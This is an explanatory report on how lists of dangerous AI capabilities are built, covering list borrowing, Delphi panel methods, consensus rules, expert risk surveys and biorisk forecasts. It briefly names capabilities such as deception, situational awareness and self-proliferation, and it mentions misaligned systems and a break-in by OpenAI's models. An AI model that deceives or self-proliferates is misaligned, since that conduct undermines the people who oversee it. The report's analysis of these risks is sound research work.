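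The collection is much more useful for finding what a list leaves out. The typical document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers all of them. A company could check its own list against all 24 and explain each omission.

### Borrowing from the debate on dual-use biology

Biologists have argued for decades about dual-use research, a category that also covers many cyber skills. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which named several kinds of "experiments of concern". Broadly, these could make a disease agent more dangerous or harder to counter, and the committee wanted experts to review them in advance. Later committees refined the approach, and in 2024 the US government issued a policy giving highest priority to research that could increase a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic.

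Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, start from that history. They cover models that are trained on large amounts of biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, or that can meaningfully manipulate such data. The eight authors work at Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities, and none lists an AI company as an affiliation.

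Pannu and colleagues take the categories of research that scientists and US policymakers had already singled out, and write an example of a corresponding AI capability for each. Laboratory work of this kind has usually depended on slow trial and error, and biological AI models are meant to speed it up or replace parts of it with computation. The researchers reason that if an experiment needs review because of what it could produce, a model that makes the same result easier to reach should be tested.

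Pannu and colleagues recommend listing capabilities instead of particular pathogens, for reasons also drawn from the earlier debate. A pathogen list is easy to follow because a laboratory either holds a listed organism or doesn't. But modern biotechnology can combine parts of different organisms, so someone could create a threat that appears on no list. A National Academies committee concluded in 2006 that it was futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. Pannu and colleagues still see a use for pathogen lists in controlling access to physical organisms, where the task is to decide who may have something that already exists.

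Pannu and colleagues also set a clear order of priority, which neither Shevlane and colleagues nor the Repository does. They argue that tests should begin with capabilities that could help create something transmissible, because a pandemic can keep spreading, whereas the damage from a toxin is self-limiting. They acknowledge that this departs from traditional biosafety practice, which focuses more on common accidents with smaller consequences.

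Precedent gives this list a firmer foundation than a workshop discussion could, but compiling it still requires judgement. The research categories come from earlier scientists and officials, but the authors chose the AI examples themselves and call them illustrative. Only one of the examples had been fully realised and scientifically validated at the time of writing. The rest describe what models might do, and confirming that a model can do them is difficult because making and testing a dangerous biological design could itself cause an accident. The US government has asked researchers to develop harmless substitutes for such tests.

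The method also works only where there is a precedent. Nobody could have derived situational awareness from the rules for laboratory research, because viruses can't recognize when they are being tested. A long history also doesn't prove that the old categories were right. Pannu and colleagues advise AI developers to learn from the shortcomings of earlier recommendations.

### A shared ancestor

The Repository's short description of "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" lists deception, weapons development and acquisition, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. These are eight of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed, often in the same words. Only long-horizon planning is missing. The short description cites no source, so a reader could easily mistake it for an independent list.

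However, the Repository's supplementary material contains a longer description of the same subdomain, in which Slattery and colleagues cite Shevlane and colleagues for every capability they name, including the missing one, which they call "strategic planning". Shevlane and colleagues are their only cited source for political strategy and for help with developing new weapons. Slattery and colleagues had already added Shevlane and colleagues' paper to their collection, as document 25, on an expert's suggestion.

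The subdomain's history is also consistent with borrowing from the 2023 paper. Weidinger's classification had no category for dangerous capabilities. Slattery and colleagues created one in their last round of revisions, when they split up a subdomain that had mixed what AI systems can do with how they behave. They don't say outright that they took its contents from the 2023 paper, but the wording and citations leave little doubt that they took most of them.

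Some entries may have additional support. For situational awareness, Slattery and colleagues cite nine other works, including papers from 2016 and 2022 that can't have borrowed from a 2023 list. But they cite nearly the same works after a sentence in a different subdomain, about AI systems that reason badly about moral questions. They may be citing the literature in general, so the citations are weak evidence that each of those papers independently identified situational awareness as dangerous.

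Agreement between lists is stronger evidence when they were compiled independently than when they copied one another. Suppose a careful researcher would list 80% of the capabilities that are dangerous and 40% of those that aren't. Finding a capability on the list then doubles the odds that it is dangerous, since 80 divided by 40 is 2. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability rises from 50% to 67%. With n independent lists of the same quality, the odds become 2ⁿ to 1, so five lists give 32 to 1, or about 97%. But if four of the five copied the first, the probability stays at 67%.

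Most borrowing falls between these extremes, because people who reuse a list may also check it. If a second team reviews the first list and keeps 95% of the truly dangerous entries but only 70% of the harmless ones, an entry that survives has a 73% chance of being truly dangerous (odds of about 2.7 to 1). The review adds some evidence, but much less than a new list, which would have raised the probability to 80%. Slattery and colleagues aimed to record what others had written, not to test whether it was true, so their inclusion of an item adds very little evidence.

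Copying a list also copies its omissions. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depend mainly on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because tests of a model reveal little about them. That was sensible for a paper about testing, but if later papers reuse the nine entries without the explanation, readers may mistake the omission for a shared conclusion that nothing else matters.

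Lists can also share contributors, and Bengio contributed to several of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employed 13 of the 2023 list's authors, so any overlap between that list and the companies' frameworks may not be independent. The Repository's sources also include the UK government's 2023 discussion paper and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so any agreement with those documents partly reflects their use as sources.

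The number of separate origins behind an entry is a better measure of its support. A reader can count these by tracing each citation to its earliest source and checking whether the same people keep appearing. On the evidence above, political strategy has one origin, even though it appears in both the 2023 paper and the Repository. Help with biological weapons has at least two, because Shevlane and colleagues came to it through AI safety, while Pannu and colleagues came to it through decades of argument about laboratory research.

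## How does an expert panel reach consensus on a list?

An expert panel usually reaches consensus by voting more than once. The experts rate each candidate for the list, see how the others rated it and why, and then rate it again. The ratings count as agreement if they are close enough under a numerical rule. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which medical researchers often use to write guidelines when the evidence is thin. Its three defining features, according to *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024), are anonymous answers, several rounds of voting, and controlled feedback, which means that the organisers decide what each expert sees of the others' answers.

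Nobody appears to have used an expert panel to reach consensus on a list of dangerous AI capabilities from start to finish, but two studies show most of what it would involve. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, used a Delphi study to build a checklist of what medical papers should report about how a panel reached consensus. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate the 24 categories of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

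### Choosing the panel and the candidates

The organisers first decide what kinds of expertise they need. For a list of AI capabilities, they would need security researchers, biologists and people who test models, and perhaps people who would have to deal with the harm, such as hospital managers. They mix professions so that no single profession's assumptions determine the result.

Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 Delphi studies and other researchers' experiments on the method. They report that mixed panels reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones. This suggests that members of a uniform panel agree partly because they are similar, though it doesn't show that mixed panels are more accurate. To get a mixed panel, methodologists recommend choosing people for their specific expertise rather than by "snowballing",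 in which participants suggest their colleagues.

In the first round of a traditional Delphi study, each expert proposes entries and the organisers merge the duplicates. Many recent studies start from a prepared list instead, which saves time but gives the organisers more influence over the result. Gattrell and colleagues drew 56 candidates from a literature review, and their steering committee turned these into 41 items for the panel. The panellists could still propose additions in the first round, which led the organisers to add seven items that the literature review had missed.

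Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate the Repository's categories, not to propose new ones. That was reasonable for a study of priorities, but a panel that builds a list must be able to add entries. Otherwise, its list will leave out whatever the starting list left out.

### Definitions and anonymous ratings

The organisers also settle the wording before anyone votes, so that experts don't disagree merely because they interpret the questions differently. Saeri and colleagues tested their questionnaire on six people who thought aloud as they filled it in. These testers considered $10 billion too low a threshold for a "catastrophic" financial loss, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. That left a $50 billion loss too large for "severe" but too small for "catastrophic". Even after this testing, the experts interpreted the questions about the welfare of AI systems so differently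 that the researchers left those ratings out of their main figures.

Long entries also cause problems. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment by Markmann and colleagues in which longer and more abstract statements received more moderate ratings. They also cite a recommendation to keep each item under about 25 words. The description of "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" that Saeri's panel rated has 56 words and covers eight capabilities, so an expert who was alarmed by cyber-offence but not worried about political strategy could not show this in the ratings. A list of individual capabilities would need a separate item for each.

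Each expert then rates the candidates privately, for example from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe concern), and writes down a reason. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of status, since a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor without either knowing it. The majority's view can still influence experts, because everyone sees it in the next step.

Question order can also affect the ratings, as Brookes and colleagues found when they showed participants blocks of questions in different sequences. They recommend random order, but only 2% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review reported using it. In the same review, 20% of studies reported including a "don't know" option, which gives experts an alternative to guessing.

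### Feedback and further rounds

After each round, the organisers send the experts the group's ratings and reasons. Saeri and colleagues showed their experts charts of the ratings, the written comments and summaries of those comments. The experts used the comments to argue with each other. One complained that colleagues were overlooking how often users provoke chatbots into producing toxic content. Another, after reading two comments about how to measure harm, asked whether the panel should be comparing AI with a world without it.

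This exchange is meant to spread information and clear up misunderstandings, but the evidence on how best to do it is mixed. In an experiment by Brookes and colleagues, patients and health professionals agreed more when the feedback showed each group's ratings separately. MacLennan and colleagues could not confirm the effect in a randomised study. Some Delphi practitioners prefer to send back only the reasons, because they fear that percentages push experts towards the majority too early.

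Meijering and Tobi found that experts changed their ratings less often when they could see their own previous answers, but detected no effect on the final consensus. Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds to save time. Seeing those answers already filled in may have made some experts less likely to reconsider, since leaving an answer alone took no effort.

### When to stop

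A panel can stop after a set number of rounds, when it reaches agreement, or when the ratings no longer change much. Stable ratings are the best sign that another vote would give the same result, but only 9% of the studies in the health review used them as a reason to stop. Nearly half didn't clearly report any stopping rule.

Gattrell and colleagues required at least 80% agreement in two rounds before an item could go on their checklist. The item asking researchers to report the role of patients and the public shows why that was sensible. In the first round 87.5% of the panel supported it, which would have been enough if only one round had been required, but support fell to 73.1% in the second round and was 76.0% in the third.

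The steering committee unanimously restored the item to the list because it considered patients' involvement essential in many studies and thought some of the panel's objections were about terminology. Gattrell and colleagues explain this openly and argue that keeping the committee separate from the panel was a strength. For a list of AI capabilities, though, the same power would let a sponsoring company or government overrule the experts, so readers would need to know who held that power and when they used it.

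A Delphi study can also end without agreement. *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-stage Delphi study that found no clear consensus on priorities. A variant called the policy Delphi doesn't aim for consensus.

### The nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol

A panel can reach consensus in a meeting by using the nominal group technique. The participants write down ideas in silence, then take turns presenting them until nobody has a new one. They clarify the ideas, vote on or rank them, and discuss the result. The silent start gives everyone time to think before hearing the others, and a trained facilitator makes sure everyone gets to speak. Logullo and colleagues report a recommended maximum of nine people, because larger groups can become dysfunctional. The method is quicker than several rounds of surveys,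 but the participants aren't anonymous, so a senior member can still sway the rest. Nine people also can't cover every field that a full list of AI capabilities needs, but they could draft a list of candidate cyber capabilities for a larger panel to rate.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private scoring with open discussion. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to choose emerging issues in biology. Participants submitted issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them, and scored them again, and the organisers combined the second scores mathematically. The discussion aimed at a shared understanding of the terms, so participants did not have to agree on the scores. There is some evidence that this works. The scan cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation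 process*, whose authors helped develop the protocol, reports that it helped experts predict which scientific findings would hold up when repeated. Those predictions can be checked against results, but whether a capability belongs on a list depends partly on how much risk to accept, which an experiment cannot settle.

### Consensus rules and a worked example

Of the 287 studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 81% defined consensus as a percentage of experts who agree, usually 70%, 75% or 80%. The percentages ranged from 40% to 100%. An earlier overview, *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, describes one review that found 11 statistical definitions of consensus.

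An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Twenty experts rate a candidate capability from 1 to 5. One gives it a 2, three give it a 3, eleven a 4, and five a 5. The median, the middle value when the ratings are put in order, is 4.

The table applies four rules to these ratings. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* required 70% of the panel to choose one of the top two ratings, while *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* required 85%. *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home* also limited opposition, allowing no more than 15% of the panel to rate an item as unimportant (here, 1 or 2). Saeri and colleagues give the last rule in their methods section.

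| Rule | Result in the example | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% rate it 4 or 5 | 80% | Yes |
| At least 85% rate it 4 or 5 | 80% | No |
| At least 70% rate it high and at most 15% rate it low | 80% high, 5% low | Yes |
| At least 90% within one point of the median, and over 60% exactly on it | 95% within one point, 55% on the median | No |

Saeri and colleagues applied their rule to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, not to ratings of severity. They also state the rule inconsistently. They require over 60% of the ratings to be on the median in their methods section and over 50% in a supplement, and they mention only the condition about 90% in some figure captions. The invented candidate fails the first version and passes the other two.

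The 70% rule measures support for the candidate, whereas Saeri's rule measures how tightly the ratings cluster. Suppose two of the experts who gave a 5 become less worried and switch to 4. Now 65% of the ratings equal the median, and the candidate passes Saeri's rule because the panel is *less* concerned about it. If all twenty experts gave it a 2, it would pass with perfect consensus, even though they all thought the capability hardly mattered. Anyone using a rule like this to build a list would also have to set a minimum median, such as 4.

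The length of the scale also matters. Lange and colleagues applied the same 75% cut-off to scales of three, five and nine points, and found the least consensus with five points and the most with nine. The number of points they counted as agreement differed between the scales, and organisers have to choose that number too.

The organisers should fix and publish the rule and the scale before they see any ratings. Otherwise, an organiser could choose the 70% rule to put the invented candidate on the list or the 85% rule to keep it off, and cite a published precedent for either choice. In the health review, only 36% of the studies reported defining consensus in advance, and 61% didn't report when they defined it. Gattrell and colleagues published their protocol beforehand, and they ask researchers in their checklist to state their definition of consensus and the reasons for it.

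### How the panel shapes the result

Even a perfect rule for deciding consensus can't correct for an unrepresentative panel. Saeri and colleagues recruited through their own database of experts, participants' suggestions, professional networks, and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or on a participant's suggestion, 20% completed the survey. People who worry about AI risk are more likely to spend hours on a survey about it, and the researchers acknowledge that experts who volunteered may be more concerned than others in their field.

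The mix of professions on a panel can decide a vote. For example, a panel of 15 security researchers and five biologists might vote on a biological capability. If 14 of the security researchers and one biologist rate it 4 or 5, it has 75% support and passes a 70% rule, even though the other four biologists did not support it. Schifano and Niederberger recommend a balanced ratio of expert groups, with at least ten people in each. They also cite advice to analyse groups separately if they have 15 to 20 members, and five biologists would be too few for that.

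It is harder to balance a panel by geography. About 79% of Saeri's panellists who gave their region were in Europe or North America, and two were in Africa. Gattrell and colleagues set out to recruit from every continent, but 81% of the people who completed their first round lived in Europe or North America. This could affect a list of AI capabilities because the severity of an attack depends on where it happens. A model that can break into mobile payment systems may seem a modest worry where most people also have bank cards, but a severe one where they don't.

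Employees of AI companies have a stake in a panel's result, but a panel without them might rate capabilities on the basis of last year's systems. Of the 227 people on Saeri's panel who stated their type of organisation, nine (4%) worked for frontier AI companies, whereas most of the people who wrote Shevlane's 2023 list did. Saeri and colleagues argue that anonymous, pooled answers limit the influence of any individual's interests. That is convincing when nine panellists out of 227 work for such companies, but it would be much less so if eight out of 20 did. Gattrell's checklist for researchers includes disclosing panellists' conflicts of interest and explaining how they were managed.

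Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts which risks they knew about and had them rate the severity of only those. This keeps out uninformed votes, but people often choose a field because they think its dangers are serious, and the researchers warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Each risk also had a somewhat different panel, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency, so differences between scores may come partly from who rated each risk. A panel building a list could ask everyone to rate every risk, then report the specialists' ratings next to the whole group's.

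Finally, panels can share contributors with other lists. Saeri's co-authors, many of whom sat on the panel, include Marta Ziosi and Stephen Casper, and Peter Slattery of the Repository helped design the study. The opinions of the 272 panelists are therefore not all independent.

### Persuasion, conformity and dropout

Ratings can converge because the experts learn from each other. Suppose a security researcher rates a model's ability to find a certain kind of software flaw at 5, then lowers her rating to 3 after reading a colleague's comment that commercial scanners already find the same flaws. She changed her rating for a reason that anyone can check, and if the scanners don't find those flaws, the rating should go back up.

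Experts may also move towards the majority because they are tired, unsure of themselves, or keen to finish the survey. Barrios and colleagues found that participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. In the worked example, 80% of the panel rated the candidate 4 or 5, so the four doubters would face this pressure in the next round. If they gave in, agreement would rise to 100% even though nobody had offered a new argument. But a large majority may also have better arguments, so a shift towards it doesn't prove conformity.

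To tell the two apart, organisers can ask everyone who changes a rating to say which comment or fact changed their mind, and publish the answers. They can also keep the level of agreement required for consensus secret. *Consensus-based guidelines for emotional intelligence interventions for first-year higher education students* told its panel that a consensus rule existed but not the percentage, so that it wouldn't influence the answers.

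Dropout can produce agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two of the experts who gave the invented candidate a 3 don't return for the next round, and everyone else repeats their earlier rating. Of the 18 remaining experts, 11 (61%) gave the median rating and 94% are within one point of it, so the candidate now passes Saeri's rule, which it failed in the previous round.

Losses on this scale are normal. In the health review, panels that didn't grow were on average 19% smaller by the final round, and 58 of Saeri's 272 experts didn't complete all three rounds. Gargon and colleagues suspect that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave, which would exaggerate the consensus, but researchers rarely examine why their experts left.

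Inviting everyone back to each round, including people who missed the last one, seems to raise the response rate. When Boel and colleagues tried this, 61% responded, compared with 46% when they invited only those who had answered the previous round. Organisers can also check whether the people who left had rated the candidates differently from those who stayed, and recalculate the result with their last ratings included. In the example, including those ratings would bring the share on the median back down to 55%, and the candidate would fail again.

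## What have expert panels found about dangerous AI capabilities?

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated an average 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. That figure covers eight capabilities together, and a "catastrophe" could be $100 billion in financial losses or a million deaths. No panel appears to have rated dangerous capabilities one at a time across AI as a whole. The closest attempt is in biology, where experts forecast how much certain skills in AI models would raise the risk of an epidemic.

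### How the 272-expert study worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them in September, October and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the data or how they interpreted it.

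The experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about. Of the experts, 120 claimed expertise in "dangerous capabilities" and 84 in "weapons and cyberattacks", the two risks closest to a list of AI capabilities.

Each expert rated each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. For example, an expert might put 5 points on negligible harm, 10 on minor, 35 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. That expert sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.5 out of 5. This format shows the expert's uncertainty, which a single rating would hide.

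The scale described each level for ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democracy. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | A brief local outage | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | A city-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Several towns lose services, or hospitals can't function | $1 million to $100 million |
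| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | Several cities without power, or a nationwide internet blackout | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Several countries without power | $100 billion or more |

The experts answered twice for each risk, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

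In the feedback between rounds, the researchers placed AI-written summaries above the experts' comments on severity. One expert later quoted an argument from a summary and replied to it. The wording of these summaries could therefore have affected the ratings, although the researchers say they checked all AI-assisted content.

### The results for capabilities

These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The 95% intervals in brackets show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts.

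| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

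Three risks tie for first place and the fifth is only 0.05 points behind, so the order within this group means very little. The chance of catastrophe distinguishes the risks better. False information is almost as severe on average as dangerous capabilities, but the experts thought it much less likely to be catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe is the more relevant column for a company list that covers only the worst harms.

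Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall from about 21% to 12%, which they can't tell apart with their data. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, they may know of safeguards already under way, or the highest estimates may have had the most room to fall. The fall therefore doesn't show that any particular safeguard works.

The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, this time from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality, at 21.6%.

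This question is a useful check on the severity ratings, which came only from people who knew the subject. Both capability-related risks stayed in the top five when everyone could vote. Some other risks changed rank considerably. For example, overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns.

### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

For some experts, the 21% chance of catastrophe included harm more ordinary than a pandemic or a collapsed power grid. One wrote that cyber attacks "already cause more economic damage per year than the catastrophic rating". This expert spread the $100 billion threshold over five years, or $20 billion a year, and argued that attacks involving AI already exceed that. On this reading, thousands of separate thefts and ransom payments could together count as a catastrophe.

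Most of the panel can't have read the question this way, or the average would have been far above 21%. But the average probably combines answers from people who were predicting a disaster with answers from people who were adding up routine crime. The same problem affects other risks. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, the lost pay would reach the catastrophic level, even if society were flourishing.

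The experts also had to decide whether to count all the harm from cybercrime or only the part that AI adds. For a capability list, only the added harm matters, because a safeguard on a model can't prevent crimes that would have happened anyway.

The levels may also not match across different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a permanent global dictatorship, which their scale puts on the same level as a million deaths, might be closer to 100 million deaths. Two experts could both answer 20% while imagining outcomes of very different scale.

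### One rating for eight capabilities

The study ranks risks rather than building a list of capabilities. It takes its categories from the AI Risk Repository, which groups eight capabilities into one item, so the 21.5% can't be divided among them.

This matters for decisions such as the opposite ones OpenAI and Google DeepMind made about persuasion in 2025. The panel's rating can't show which company was right. The closest evidence is that 22.1% chose disinformation and influence as a top concern, but that category also includes surveillance and censorship, and it describes how people use AI rather than what a model can do.

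"Weapons and cyberattacks" is just as broad, ranging from cheap malware to autonomous and nuclear weapons. It also overlaps with "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues put harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also come from an accident or a misaligned system. But one expert justified a rating for dangerous capabilities with casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine, which fit the other category better. The two figures of about 21% therefore partly measure the same fear, and adding them would be a mistake.

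Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations aren't about capabilities: power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Environmental harm had the same 12% as dangerous capabilities, but only 34 raters. Governments may need to compare such different problems, but a developer deciding what to test a model for does not, because tests of a model's skills don't measure things like a data centre's water use.

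The researchers used broad categories because more detailed ones would have made the survey too long. This was reasonable for their purpose, since they also asked for 28 other ratings per risk, covering how vulnerable seven types of organisation or person and 14 industries were to it, and how responsible each of the seven types was for addressing it. A survey about capabilities could drop these questions and use the time to rate the eight capabilities separately. Saeri and colleagues suggest that later studies examine the highest-priority categories in more detail.

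They also applied no consensus rule to severity, because they thought the usual rules didn't suit answers spread over five levels. An average of 21.5% could mean that everyone on the panel gave roughly that figure, or that half said 3% and half said 40%. The panel did reach consensus on some other questions, agreeing, for example, that the national security sector is highly or extremely vulnerable both to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks.

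### How reliable are the probabilities?

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, where events rated 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The panellists were specialists in AI risk and had not shown that they could forecast accurately. The researchers cite earlier work in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, did.

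The panel relied on volunteers and specialists, who may be more worried than their colleagues, and this could push the figures in the same direction. But generalist forecasters may know too little about virology or software flaws to tell 24 technical risks apart, which is why the researchers wanted specialists.

Saeri and colleagues checked their results against those of forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so by this loose standard 21.5% would be consistent with anything down to about 2%. The comparison is also difficult because definitions differ. For example, an earlier forecasting tournament produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for events that killed 800 million people.

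This uncertainty weakens one of the study's strongest claims. The researchers argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, citing US dam safety guidelines. Engineers assessing a dam can use records of earlier failures and measurements of the structure. The AI panel had much less evidence, so its 12% estimate deserves less confidence than a 12% estimate for a dam failure. It is still a good reason to investigate, because even a 1.2% chance of harm on this scale would be alarming.

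The panel finished eight months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and nobody has asked the same experts whether the break-in changed their minds.

### The 2023 study that found no consensus

Stahl and colleagues had hoped that a Delphi study would identify the most pressing ethical and human rights issues in AI and the best ways to address them. They identified 1,200 experts and invited 231. The three rounds ran from October 2019 to October 2020 and produced 41, 26 and 43 usable responses.

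Unlike Saeri's panel, this one began with open questions. The experts mentioned a lack of transparency 19 times, privacy and discrimination 17 times each, and security twice. Cyber attacks and military uses got their own entries only in the second round, when the researchers added issues from other parts of their project. The question was about ethics and human rights, so the experts had little reason to mention dangerous capabilities. Their answers show how strongly the opening question shapes a list, even when the panel writes the entries itself.

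In the second round, the most pressing issue depended on the measure. Misuse of data ranked first for the number of people affected, discrimination for significance, and job losses for likely public attention. The panel also rated 52 possible remedies, and in the third round each expert chose up to three of the 15 that scored highest. Better methods for testing AI systems got the most votes, 16 of 117, but the experts who chose this remedy disagreed about who should develop the tests, with suggestions including "global experts", "Europe" and "industries".

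Stahl and colleagues concluded that there was no clear consensus. They suggest that "AI" is too broad a term for experts to agree on, and that the issues are too entangled to rank separately. The first explanation is a good argument for asking about narrow capabilities. The study's design may also have contributed. The researchers describe no numerical rule for consensus, and because the responses were anonymous even to them, they couldn't tell whether anyone had changed their mind between rounds.

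Stahl's 2020 panel and Saeri's 2025 panel answered different questions, but their votes were about equally scattered, so they don't show that experts moved from disagreement to agreement. Stahl's panel cast 117 votes on 15 remedies. An even spread would have given each remedy about eight votes, and the favourite got twice that. Saeri's panel chose among 24 risks. An even spread would have made each risk a top concern for at most 12.5% of the experts, and the favourite got 26.8%, also about twice its even share. Stahl's team reported the scatter as a failure to agree, while Saeri's team reported it alongside a ranking.

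### Forecasts for specific capabilities in biology

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that language models had gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

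The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without the new capabilities and 1.5% with them. Setting a risk threshold requires a figure like this difference of 1.2 percentage points, because it isolates the risk that the model adds. If the estimate is right, these capabilities would cause at least 1,200 deaths a year on average (1.2% of 100,000), though in most years they would cause none.

This design avoids several problems with the 272-expert study. The harm is a single event with a death toll, so small thefts can't add up to the threshold. The capability comes with a test, so anyone with access to a model can check whether it has reached the level that worried the experts. But the 1.5% covers several capabilities and doesn't show which matter most. The experts also made forecasts about capabilities the researchers had chosen, and didn't vote on which ones belong on a list.

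The two studies' estimates are hard to reconcile. A risk of 1.5% a year adds up to about 7% over five years, far below the 21.0% that Saeri's panel gave for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. Either that panel rated biological risks higher, or most of its 21.0% came from other harms, such as war or cybercrime.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial. In the trial, Active Site, a nonprofit, tested whether language models helped novices with laboratory work. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted them. The models were less useful than most forecasters had expected. The forecasters were also too optimistic about novices who had only the internet. Their median prediction was that 12% would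 succeed at three core tasks, and 7% did.

The error is a reason to treat the 1.5% with caution, since forecasters who overestimate how much a model helps beginners may also overestimate how much it adds to the risk of an attack. But one trial can't show that experts always overestimate, and predicting what novices can do in a laboratory is a different task from predicting an epidemic.

Researchers can also estimate the risk from individual capabilities without a panel vote. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* defines several capability thresholds, one of which covers future systems that help plan and carry out complex attacks. Its model divides bioterrorism into stages and draws on past cases, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. The report's authors decide how to use the experts' evidence, so its thresholds belong with the research lists.

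A panel on cyber capabilities could use the epidemic study's format. Its experts might estimate the probability that criminals will shut down at least 50 hospitals for a week in 2028, first as things stand and then if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used server software without expert help. They could repeat the second estimate for each capability on a draft list. With nine capabilities, each expert would make ten forecasts, and comparing the other nine with the first would show which capabilities the panel thought added the most risk.

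## How do governments and international bodies settle on a list?

Governments usually appoint people to draft a list, invite comments on it, and then decide what to keep. Experts advise them but don't settle the list by vote. The EU used this method for its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which names four risks that every company following it must assess. California and New York instead define a level of harm in law and leave developers to work out which capabilities could cause it. Governments don't yet appear to share a detailed list, although scientists from rival countries have agreed on some short ones.

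### Who wrote the EU's list

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it gives only examples of those risks. The Code of Practice specifies them. The Code is voluntary, though *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The analysis is by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI and took part in the consultations.

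The European Commission's AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office looked for expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and for a mix of genders and regions. Nine of them led the work on the chapter about severe risks.

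The rule on financial interests is a clear difference from Shevlane's 2023 list, most of whose authors worked for AI companies. But the drafters still had ties to earlier lists. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung had co-authored the 2023 paper, and Anderljung had also co-authored Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds.

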